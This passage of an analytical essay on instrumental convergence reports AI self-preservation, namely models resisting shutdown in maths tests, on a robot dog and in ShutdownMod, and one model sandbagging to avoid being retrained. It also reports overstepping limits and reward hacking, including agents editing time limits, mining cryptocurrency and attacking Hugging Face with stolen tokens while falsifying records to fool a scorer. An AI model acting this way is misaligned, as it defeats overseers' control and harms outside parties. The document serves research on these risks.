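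More reasoning weakened the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed it in 69.8% of scenarios with little reasoning and in 37.9% with a lot. This drop is more consistent with a quick response that the model corrects when it thinks for longer. If the bias came from a correct calculation that the role required survival, one would expect more reasoning to strengthen it.

A University of California study found that models sometimes acted to preserve other models. According to Fortune (2026), this may reflect human writing, in which people protect those they care about. A model pursuing only its own task would have no reason to do this unless it needed the other model's help.

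Language models can learn from examples to argue against their own shutdown, though this is still some way from preventing it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on answers that object to shutdown because it would lose accumulated context or leave work unfinished. The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios, and a separate model scored them from 1 to 10 for self-preserving arguments or actions. One conversation that scored 8 contained clear arguments for staying on, but no refusal or deception.

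Later stages of training may matter too. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, which found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. This could happen because people reward answers that sound determined to help. But questionnaire answers don't show what a model would do in the maths test, or why.

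Models' own explanations are also weak evidence, since they may not match what produced the behaviour. They are more useful when an experimenter tests them. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh (2026) tested the explanations of DeepSeek R1, which deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test. The model had read in a document that if it scored above 50%, its developers would not deploy it and would remove some of what it had learned. It kept its score at or below 50% in about 60% of runs, which looked like self-protection.

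Its reasoning suggested instead that it thought the user wanted a low score, because the prompt said the test would determine whether it could be deployed. When Kroiz and Singh removed that sentence and made other changes to clarify the user's wishes, the rate fell to between 4% and 7%, close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. In a similar comparison, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero. These results support the confusion explanation more strongly than the maths test does, because the researchers didn't have to order the models to try their best. But one of the changes labelled the consequences as information for developers only, which may have made them seem less relevant to the models.

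### A robot dog

Palisade Research later tested for shutdown resistance on a physical robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room with a large red shutdown button. In some runs, when the model saw a person press the button, it prevented the shutdown and kept patrolling.

The model controlling the robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the simulated rate but did not eliminate it. Ten trials are too few for a precise estimate, and three cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The trials show that the behaviour isn't limited to maths problems in a terminal. However, the dog still had an unfinished job, so they don't show whether the model resisted out of calculation or habit.

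### The newest models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, ran the broadest recent test in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of AI agents doing programming work, then observed what a model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Grok 4.6, using six kinds of request.

The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request really came from their operator. With this check available, they failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' conversations. The table shows Terminal-Bench 2, where the researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In a further test, they hid a fake request to stop in files that the agent had to read, and the right response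 was to keep working.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

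Without the signature check, Fable 5 often kept working after a genuine request to stop, but it also ignored almost every fake one. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for both. Some failures to stop may come from guarding against impostors, a fourth explanation besides calculation, habit and imitation.

Suspicion doesn't explain every failure. In the developers' conversations, 60.8% of failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those conversations, the model said the task came first. In one programming test, Kimi confirmed a shutdown request but asked for a delay because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair. In another, it received a budget warning with an order to stop at once and treated it as a reason to work faster.

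These reasons sound instrumental, and one comparison fits that reading. With the signature check, the rate of failing to stop was lowest when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. Finishing then has little value, much as in the second row of the table of causes. But the requests also differed in wording and in the reason they gave. Without the check, the rate was lowest when a human overseer gave an emergency order. In 77% of the failures in those tests, the model silently continued without asking for a delay or refusing, which could easily be habit.

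Palisade's test and the one by Biyani and colleagues measure different things, so the low rates for the newest models don't show that Palisade's result has disappeared. Grok 4.6 failed to stop in 0.4% of the tests in the table, whereas Grok 4 prevented the shutdown in 72% of Palisade's runs with an instruction to allow it. Biyani and colleagues tested whether a model would stop when asked. They gave it no opportunity to interfere with the shutdown itself, and they would have counted a model as fully compliant even if it had talked its operator out of ever making the request.

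## AI agents that took extra time, computing power or access

A model that ignores a request to stop keeps something it already has. Other AI agents have taken things nobody gave them, such as a longer time limit, processing power meant for something else, or internet access. This would clearly have helped with the task in some cases, but in at least one the purpose is unclear.

### A research program that ran out of time

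In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a program that uses an existing language model to carry out small machine learning studies. It generates an idea, modifies code, runs experiments and writes a paper. Each experiment had a time limit. The paper *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) reports that when experiments exceeded this limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiment faster.

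Extra time helped with the task, since an unfinished experiment leaves nothing to write about. But faster code might have helped too, so the incentive to extend the limit was only as strong as the extra chance of usable results that a longer limit would have given.

The system probably wasn't calculating anything of the kind. The same paper describes one run in which it saved a copy of its work after every training step, filling nearly a terabyte of storage, and another in which its code kept relaunching the program until somebody intervened. Both runs used far more resources than the experiment needed, but this looks like the result of ordinary programming mistakes, and neither mistake made a good paper more likely.

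### Mining cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a case that is harder to explain. The team was training a model called ROME as an agent, rewarding it for completing programming and command-line tasks, when a firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an outside attack or a wrong setting, but the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. According to the paper, the model had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, although it had not been prompted to do either.

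The paper calls these events instrumental side effects of training, but it doesn't explain how the agent would have used the cryptocurrency. Mined coins would help with a programming task only if the agent could spend them on something useful before the task ended. Mining also takes processing power away from other work. Unless the tasks had some feature that the paper leaves out, the incentive to mine was zero or negative. The model may instead have been repeating something from its training text, which would have included plenty of mining software. The case is good evidence that an agent diverted computing power, but it doesn't tell us much about why.

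### Ordinary tasks that nobody could finish

In May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it couldn't open them because it had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to reach the internet by attacking an internal server from which agents download software.

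Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that other agents might have the file and left a note on the same server asking them to upload it. The next day, an agent with internet access in the same training experiment searched for the file on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. It used somebody else's publicly exposed login token.

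Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gives a similar example in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. A model that METR was testing accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then spent a few hours trying to hack into METR to restart the service. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

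Filling in a spreadsheet is about as harmless as fetching coffee. The agent's attempt to get online was resource acquisition but not reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task. If the agent had obtained the documents, it could have completed the spreadsheet much as its designers intended. It is less clear whether the protein search was reward hacking, since the agent looked on Hugging Face partly because it thought the exercise itself might have come from there.

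A blocked task gives an agent an unusually strong reason to look for extra access. Suppose it can complete the task by permitted means with probability s. If it first tries to get extra access, the attempt ends its run with probability q. Otherwise the access has a probability b of rescuing a run that would have failed. Trying for access then scores

(1 − q)(s + (1 − s)b),

compared with s for staying within the rules. With b and q both at 5%, the results are:

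| Chance of success by permitted means | Stay within the rules | Try for extra access | Incentive to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.770 | −0.030 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.499 | −0.001 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

An agent with a good chance of succeeding honestly would risk that chance by taking extra time, computing power or access. If the task is impossible, the agent has no such chance to lose, so it has an incentive to try to take them however dangerous the attempt is, as long as it might work. Threatening to fail the agent won't deter it, because it would fail anyway.

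Designers could give credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In this example, the credit would have to be worth nearly half a point, because an agent could still submit the report after an attempt that found nothing. Real agents seem to respond to being blocked, since they broke the rules much more often in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office jobs when the approved procedure didn't work.

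### A hacking test with unsolvable problems

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The instructions prohibited any other method and stated that using one would count as a failure.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what happened between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of its production workers, which are programs that process data for the site, and downloaded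 four of its private code repositories. Agents also gained access to the internet, other people's login details and a rented computing environment belonging to an unrelated customer of another company.

Many of the agents could not have done what OpenAI asked. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, though they didn't intend this. Cotra says the overwhelming majority of the agents active on the board had impossible problems, but that some had solvable ones.

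One of the agents with a solvable problem helped the others cheat. Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any problem without attacking the program. The agent with the solvable problem then retrieved its flag properly and confirmed that the calculation gave the same answer.

Submitting a calculated flag would have been plain reward hacking, and it would have worked, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way.

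| What an agent does with an impossible problem | Score from OpenAI's actual scorer | Score from the scorer the agents expected |
|---|---|---|
| Stops without a flag | 0 | 0 |
| Submits the calculated flag | 1 | 0 |
| Makes the calculated flag look legitimate | 1 | 1, if the scorer is fooled |

The attack on Hugging Face could not improve the agents' results under the actual scorer, since they could already get full marks. But the agents expected a different scorer, and any clue about how to fool it could have added up to a full point. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. That is right about what OpenAI wanted and what the instructions permitted, but the attack still had a purpose given how the agents expected to be scored.

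The extra time, computing power and access seem to have gained the agents little. Wijk and colleagues found no general method that got past the expected check during the week they studied. Many of the runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, stopped abruptly early on 12 July, probably before those agents could submit anything.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. The investigation found that most focused more on the scorer than on the answers. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and one agent could have several motives.

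| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records of other attempts. The July account was therefore more incomplete than wrong, especially since an agent might have wanted those records to see how the scorer had judged the other attempts.

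These figures are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that same model, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI could also redact the published report, although Wijk and colleagues say they stand by its conclusions.

### Access that might come in useful

Cotra argues that the agents took many of their actions for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons", without a specific idea of how each one would help them cheat. Her main example is their effort to get better internet access, since agents often described such things as general capabilities that might help the group. She sees this as a change from earlier reward hacking, in which a model would typically find the software tests and edit them so that its work passed.

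The table partly supports her. Two thirds of the agents wanted infrastructure or login details, and nearly half were just exploring. But at least 97 of the 100 were interested in the scorer, so almost all of those that gathered general-purpose access also had a particular use in mind for it. They seem to have collected things that would help with many plans before they knew which plan would work. This is close to what Bostrom's thesis predicts, and it doesn't require the agents to value access for its own sake.

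One of the leading agents assigned other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ones running its own test, although it judged a connection unlikely. They found none, and the leading agent then appeared to give up on the attack. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may only have run out of time.

Many of these agents also had almost nothing to lose by exploring. An agent with an impossible problem and days of computing time left had little else to use that time for. If searching Hugging Face had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a pass, and no effect on the score otherwise, the incentive to search was 0.001. A maximiser would act on an incentive that small, although most people would need a far better reason to break into another company's servers.

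### Risking one's own task for the group

Some of the agents' experiments make less sense for an agent that pursues only its own score. To learn how the scorer worked, an agent had to set up a device that would report to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. The agent could learn nothing from the report, and a mistake might have made it fail.

Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen a calculated flag and believed the scorer would fail them for it. Suppose such an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The experiment would lower the agent's own expected score by 0.02 but raise the expected total for all the agents by 2.98. Volunteering therefore makes sense only if the agent's goal includes the others'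 success, or if it treats their requests as instructions.

Either could have come from training. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate through an approved tool, and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggests that earlier training may have rewarded them as a group. Their generosity had limits, though. The agent that first proposed the reporting devices later considered using one to test a new way of cheating, but deleted it after estimating that the new method would help in less than 5% of cases, while the risk to its own run might be over 20%. The agent's comparison, based on its own estimates, is almost the same as the test for an incentive.

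### Reward hacking, faulty set-ups and imitation

Most of the agents on the board were trying to hack the reward, which means passing without solving the problem. This is compatible with an explanation based on resource acquisition, because acquiring resources can be a means of reward hacking. The spreadsheet agent sought access without trying to cheat the scorer. An agent that just submitted a calculated flag would have cheated the scorer without needing access to anybody's servers. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents acquired resources in order to hack the reward.

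The faulty set-up gave the agents much of their opportunity. OpenAI ran the tests without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, and its agents shared one software server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity brought the server down. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

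Most students faced with an unanswerable exam question would not go into the examiner's office to get the answer, even if the door were unlocked. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The mention of peers may matter as much as the impossible task. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread the problems evenly among them, at least 6,000 had impossible ones, yet only about 1,200 agents used the board. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been on it for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. So contact with agents that were already attacking seems to have predicted joining much better than having an impossible problem did. Agents that never found the board may have cheated in other ways.

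Imitation probably explains some of the agents' language. Cotra says that training on human text gave them concepts such as sacrifice and the collective, while reinforcement learning made them pursue goals persistently. But the investigators found very little reasoning in which agents worried about people finding out, and one would expect more of it if the agents had been acting out stories about rogue machines. Agents did try to falsify the record of their actions, but they did this to fool an automated scorer, and they left alone the written reasoning in which they described the plan.

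Habit is a more serious possibility. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use earlier message boards and get onto the internet, and doing so may have earned rewards. Cotra thinks this could explain why agents were so eager to join a board, but not the whole attack, since nothing like the attack had happened in training. She thinks the agents combined learned tendencies with general planning. That seems the most reasonable reading of the transcripts, which contain both hasty decisions to join in and careful estimates of risk.

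Running the same model on solvable problems, and on impossible problems unrelated to hacking, would help separate these causes. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model. Cotra considers the impossibility of the tasks a clearer cause than their subject, partly because OpenAI reported that an agent given an impossible biology task also broke out of its test environment. But she allows that the subject may have contributed, if only because a problem about existing software gave the agents a reason to look for help online.

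## Whether the classic examples are typical of goals in general

The proof, coffee and cauldron examples show that some objectives give a machine a reason to take resources or stay switched on. Writers chose these examples because the incentive is easy to see, so the examples don't show how common such objectives are. A few mathematicians and philosophers have tried to find out by describing a situation, considering every objective a machine could have in it, and counting those that favour staying on.

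### Three objectives in four

Suppose a robot comes to a fork in a corridor. If it turns left, it switches off for good. If it turns right, it can choose the kitchen, the library or the garden, and it stays there forever. We know nothing about its objective, so let each of the four endings have an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie to the right, so turning right is the robot's best choice three times in four.

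The best of three such rewards averages 0.75 and a single one averages 0.5, so the robot gains an average of 0.25 by turning right. If the hall led to 99 rooms, turning right would be best 99 times in 100.

The proportion is the same without random numbers. Rewards of 10, 4, 2 and 1 can be distributed among the four endings in 24 ways. In six of them the 10 goes to being off, and in the other 18 the robot does better by turning right. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) counts objectives in this way, and contains the theorem that Alex Turner was trying to prove at the time of the coffee debate. The theorem concerns an agent that can end up in a shutdown state it can never leave, or settle in at least one other state. Whatever the rewards are, at least as many arrangements of them favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up switched off. The figure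 of three in four comes from the number of endings in this example, not from the theorem.

Here, the power of a state is roughly the average reward an agent could earn from that state onward, across a wide range of objectives. In the example, the hall has a power of 0.75 and being off has a power of 0.5. An agent "seeks power" if it moves to a state with more power, which doesn't have to involve ruling over anyone.

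Turner and colleagues also apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its usual rules but allowing any rewards. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends at a single "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other endings. Most rewards therefore make it best to avoid dying immediately, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

The result on shutdown depends on these assumptions:

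1. The task is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
2. The agent follows an optimal policy.
3. It cares about its average reward in the long run, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1.
4. "Most" objectives means most arrangements of the rewards, with equal weight for each.

The third assumption makes a large difference. With a discount factor of 0, the robot at the fork would compare only the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the hall, so turning right would be best half the time, however many rooms lay beyond. A separate theorem covers every discount factor, but it requires the options on one side to include an exact copy of those on the other.

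The theorem also doesn't cover a machine that takes over data centres. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with a discount factor close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Imperfect agents and trained agents

No real machine finds the best plan every time. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable if changing its settings, such as which outcomes have high rewards, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to a larger set. One of their examples is a rule that optimises nothing. It takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so it chooses B for five of the six settings.

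Suppose the robot at the fork picks each ending with a probability proportional to that ending's reward, and the rewards are 10, 4, 2 and 1. If being off has the reward of 10, the robot switches itself off 59% of the time. If being off has a reward of 4, 2 or 1, it does so 24%, 12% or 6% of the time, respectively. The robot is still more likely to stay on in three of the four cases.

The paper also describes a "stubborn" rule that makes the same choice whatever its settings. A robot that always turned left, whether it wanted something from the kitchen or the garden, would be stubborn, and the theorem would not apply to it. So the theorem allows for machines that always accept shutdown, as long as their acceptance doesn't depend on how rewarding the alternatives are.

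Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what happens when training has already narrowed the possible goals. Their example, an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun, resembles the mug robot that learned to go to the window instead of the table. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

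Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal at random from all those that fit its training. They then put it in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it visited in training. Since the training rewards don't depend on the new states, swapping the rewards of those states gives another goal that fits. If the agent can reach n new states to which it can keep returning, and its discount factor is high enough, then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one choice over the other make it avoid shutdown. With three such states, the share is at least three in four.

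The discount factor limits which states count towards n. A room where the agent can stay counts only if the discounted number of moments it spends there is more than 1. The agent must therefore be able to reach the room within 22 steps if the factor is 0.9, or within 459 steps if it is 0.99.

The proof also requires that rewards are never negative. If the agent lost a point for every hour it ran, shutting down would stop the losses, and many more goals could favour shutdown.

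### Nobody assigns a task at random

The owner of a coffee robot chooses its objective deliberately rather than at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design machines. They describe what might happen if nobody used judgment, whereas we want to know what happens when designers do. If the owner of the robot at the fork gives the highest reward to being off, the robot turns left, and the 18 arrangements that would have sent it right don't matter.

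Thorstad (2026) takes this further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by imagining a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to rearrange the values so that he would prefer a crime, without making him much more likely to commit one.

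Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that one that avoids bad power-seeking may still be hard to specify. Krakovna and Kramar's result strengthens this reply because it applies even when the designer chooses the training reward well. The agent can still learn a different goal that fits the same training. This happened in CoinRun. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

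The weak point is the assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random from those that fit its training. Krakovna and Kramar list this among the assumptions that need more work, and training might well make some of the fitting goals more likely than others. Developers can also make the situation more familiar by including many occasions in training when the agent should shut down. Goals that would lead the agent to resist on those occasions then no longer fit.

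Thorstad also objects to the counting itself, using an example in which "Dreamland" replaces the single off state. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 rooms and the hall on the right still has three, the best ending is in Dreamland 97 times in 100. Either designers have an easy way to keep nearly any machine harmless, or counting states is a poor way to predict what machines will pursue.

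One can reply that an objective need not reward different states differently. If it rewards all 97 rooms equally, they count as one ending, and turning right is again best three times in four. A coffee robot, for example, would score zero in every room of Dreamland. This reply seems right to me, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim to know nothing about the machine's goals. They are assuming that the goals concern things outside the machine, such as coffee, more than how the machine spends its time when idle.

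Thorstad also says that the theorems make their agents both too wise and too foolish, because researchers assume the agents are clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple rewards that leave no room for moral understanding. He argues that real systems are different, and cites a test in which he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

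A machine's answer to a shocking question is limited evidence of how it will act during a long task. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. Still, a machine's understanding probably does affect which goals it is likely to have, and the theorems don't account for that.

### Keeping options open without staying alive

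The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that a machine's desires might be random but finds less convergence than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. In a single decision with no later choices, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if only one of them lets her survive or acquire resources.

The robot at the fork shows how this fits with Turner's result. Suppose the robot still chooses between left and right, but a die roll decides which room it enters if it turns right. The robot can then no longer choose a room later, which was the whole advantage of turning right. Turning right now offers the average of three random rewards instead of the best of them, so the chance that it is better than being off falls to one half.

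Gallow does find that Sia favours acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she sees one new prize a day for ten days and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. She takes the first prize only if she likes it better than the other nine, so she waits nine times in ten. He also finds that she tends to leave less to chance and, in many decisions, to keep her present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the last claim, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

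None of this amounts to a preference for survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most five rounds, there are six possible plans, and five of them start with roulette. If she were equally likely to follow any of the six, she would die in about a third of games, although she could have stayed alive by taking the safe option.

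His milk example is closer to everyday tasks. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her mind or hoarding resources would just keep you waiting. The coffee formula gives the same result when the loss from delay exceeds the gain from extra safety.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the older view. An agent that survives can usually do nothing, which leads to much the same future as if it had been destroyed, but it can also act. Survival then adds options without removing any, and Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose such an expansion of its options. If a resource extends what the agent can do in every direction, as money or computing power roughly might, almost any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it and accept some small risk to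 get it.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly about what goals can concern. Gallow allows Sia to care which act she performed, so being destroyed and surviving idly may have different values for her. Tarsney treats them as the same outcome. His model fits the classic examples better, because an objective that scores only delivered coffee gives a destroyed robot and an idle one the same score.

Gallow's roulette game is also unusual in that the safe option leaves Sia alive but with nothing left to decide. In most tasks people give to machines, it is the machine that is off that has nothing left to decide, so keeping options open usually favours staying on. Gallow is still right that keeping options open does not always favour survival.

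Tarsney himself shows that more options don't always attract a random agent. In one of his cases, there are three possible outcomes, and the agent can either accept a fixed lottery or move on to a choice between two others:

| | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Later choice A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Later choice B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

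The chance of outcome 3 is the same whatever the agent chooses, so only the other two outcomes matter. An agent that prefers outcome 1 accepts the fixed lottery, and one that prefers outcome 2 moves on and takes B. The two preferences are equally likely, and neither kind of agent wants A, the extra option.

Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that in such cases, which choice gives more power often depends on what the agent wants. He expects his results to predict behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since so much power would leave few possibilities out of reach.

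### Some power and a catastrophic amount

Even if most objectives favour gaining some power, they may not favour gaining enough to endanger everybody. This distinction is the main point of Thorstad's 2026 paper. He finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue them. Thorstad argues that even the second claim is too weak to show that power-seeking machines threaten humanity's survival or control of its future. Showing that requires "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the much stronger claim that these agents would pursue such things so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

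Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world, because people have other values that make the more extreme steps unattractive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't always destroy their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about the people living in those rival countries.

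The fork can show how much such values matter. Suppose the robot can avoid shutdown only by harming somebody, and its objective subtracts c for the harm. The rewards still lie between 0 and 1. If n rooms lie to the right, the share of random objectives for which turning right is still best is

n/(n + 1) − c + c^(n + 1)/(n + 1).

| Points lost for the harm, c | Share that turn right with 3 rooms | Share that turn right with 99 rooms |
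|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 1.4% | 9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Adding rooms makes avoiding shutdown more attractive, but it can't offset a penalty as large as the whole range of rewards. The shutdown theorem corresponds to the top row, where staying on has no downside. Disempowering humanity belongs in the bottom row for any objective that gives serious weight to people's welfare.

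A catastrophe therefore requires an objective that ignores the harm, gives it far too little weight, or values something else so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm. Thorstad doesn't think ordinary mistakes produce such objectives. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. He accepts that training can produce unintended goals, but notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

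Thorstad's argument works well against anyone who infers a catastrophe from the theorems alone. It is less effective against the wider argument he attributes to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. Thorstad asks whether a wide range of agents would do so, but if companies build many powerful systems, a small minority could be enough. The maximiser whose only goal is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also in the top row, however unusual it is. The theorems don't show how many real systems would resemble it.

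### What the counts mean for one task

Once somebody has written down an objective, its incentives don't depend on what other objectives would favour. Whether the coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch depends on whether the chance of shutdown outweighs the delay from disabling it. This is true whether 99% of objectives favour disabling the switch or only 1% do.

The counts are more useful when the designer isn't sure which goal the machine has learned. Suppose she is 95% confident that her robot learned the goal she intended, and has checked that this goal gives it no reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose also that if it didn't learn that goal, it learned a random one, with no penalty for staying on. With three rooms to the right of the fork, the chance that the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown is then 0.05 × 0.75, or about 4%. With 99 rooms it is only about 5%. If better testing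 halved her doubt about the goal, the chance would fall to about 2.5%, even with 99 rooms.

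## Which features of a task create the incentives and which remove them

When somebody has already written down an objective, it is more useful to examine the task's features than to count random objectives, because changing a single feature can create, strengthen or remove an incentive. The table compares five of the earlier cases, including ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

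| Feature | Riemann hypothesis | Coffee | Cauldron | Maths with a shutdown notice | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do more resources raise the score? | yes | hardly | slightly | no | yes, the agents thought |
| Does their cost count? | no | only as delay | no | no | no |
| Can the agent verify success? | yes | yes | never completely | yes | only in part |
| How far ahead do results count? | no limit | until delivery | as long as the cauldron must stay full | until the last answer | until submission |
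| Does interruption mean failure? | yes | before delivery | until it is full | yes | before submission |
| Can the agent reach the harmful action? | assumed | assumed | assumed | yes | yes |
| Is it unsure of the objective? | no | no | no | if instructions conflict | yes, about the scorer |
| Can it succeed by permitted means? | unknown in advance | usually | yes | not after the notice | often not |

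These cases differ in several features at once, so comparing two of them rarely shows what a single feature does. Changing one feature within a case is more informative.

### One change at a time

In the theorem-proving task, a maximiser took all thousand data centres when there was no penalty for taking them, but only ten when each one lowered its score by a thousandth of the value of a proof.

Verification matters most in the case of the machine that had to make exactly a million paperclips. It kept recounting because it could never be certain of the total, and it could have stopped if it had a counter it had reason to trust completely. In ExploitGym, agents could check that a flag was correct, but not whether the scorer would accept how they had obtained it. If OpenAI had told them that only the flag counted, they would have lost most of their reason to attack Hugging Face, although they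 could still have cheated by calculating the flag.

A longer time horizon increased the incentive to guard the cauldron. The incentive was 0.024 when the cauldron had to stay full for a day and 0.9998 when it had to stay full for a year, with the same broom and the same hourly risk.

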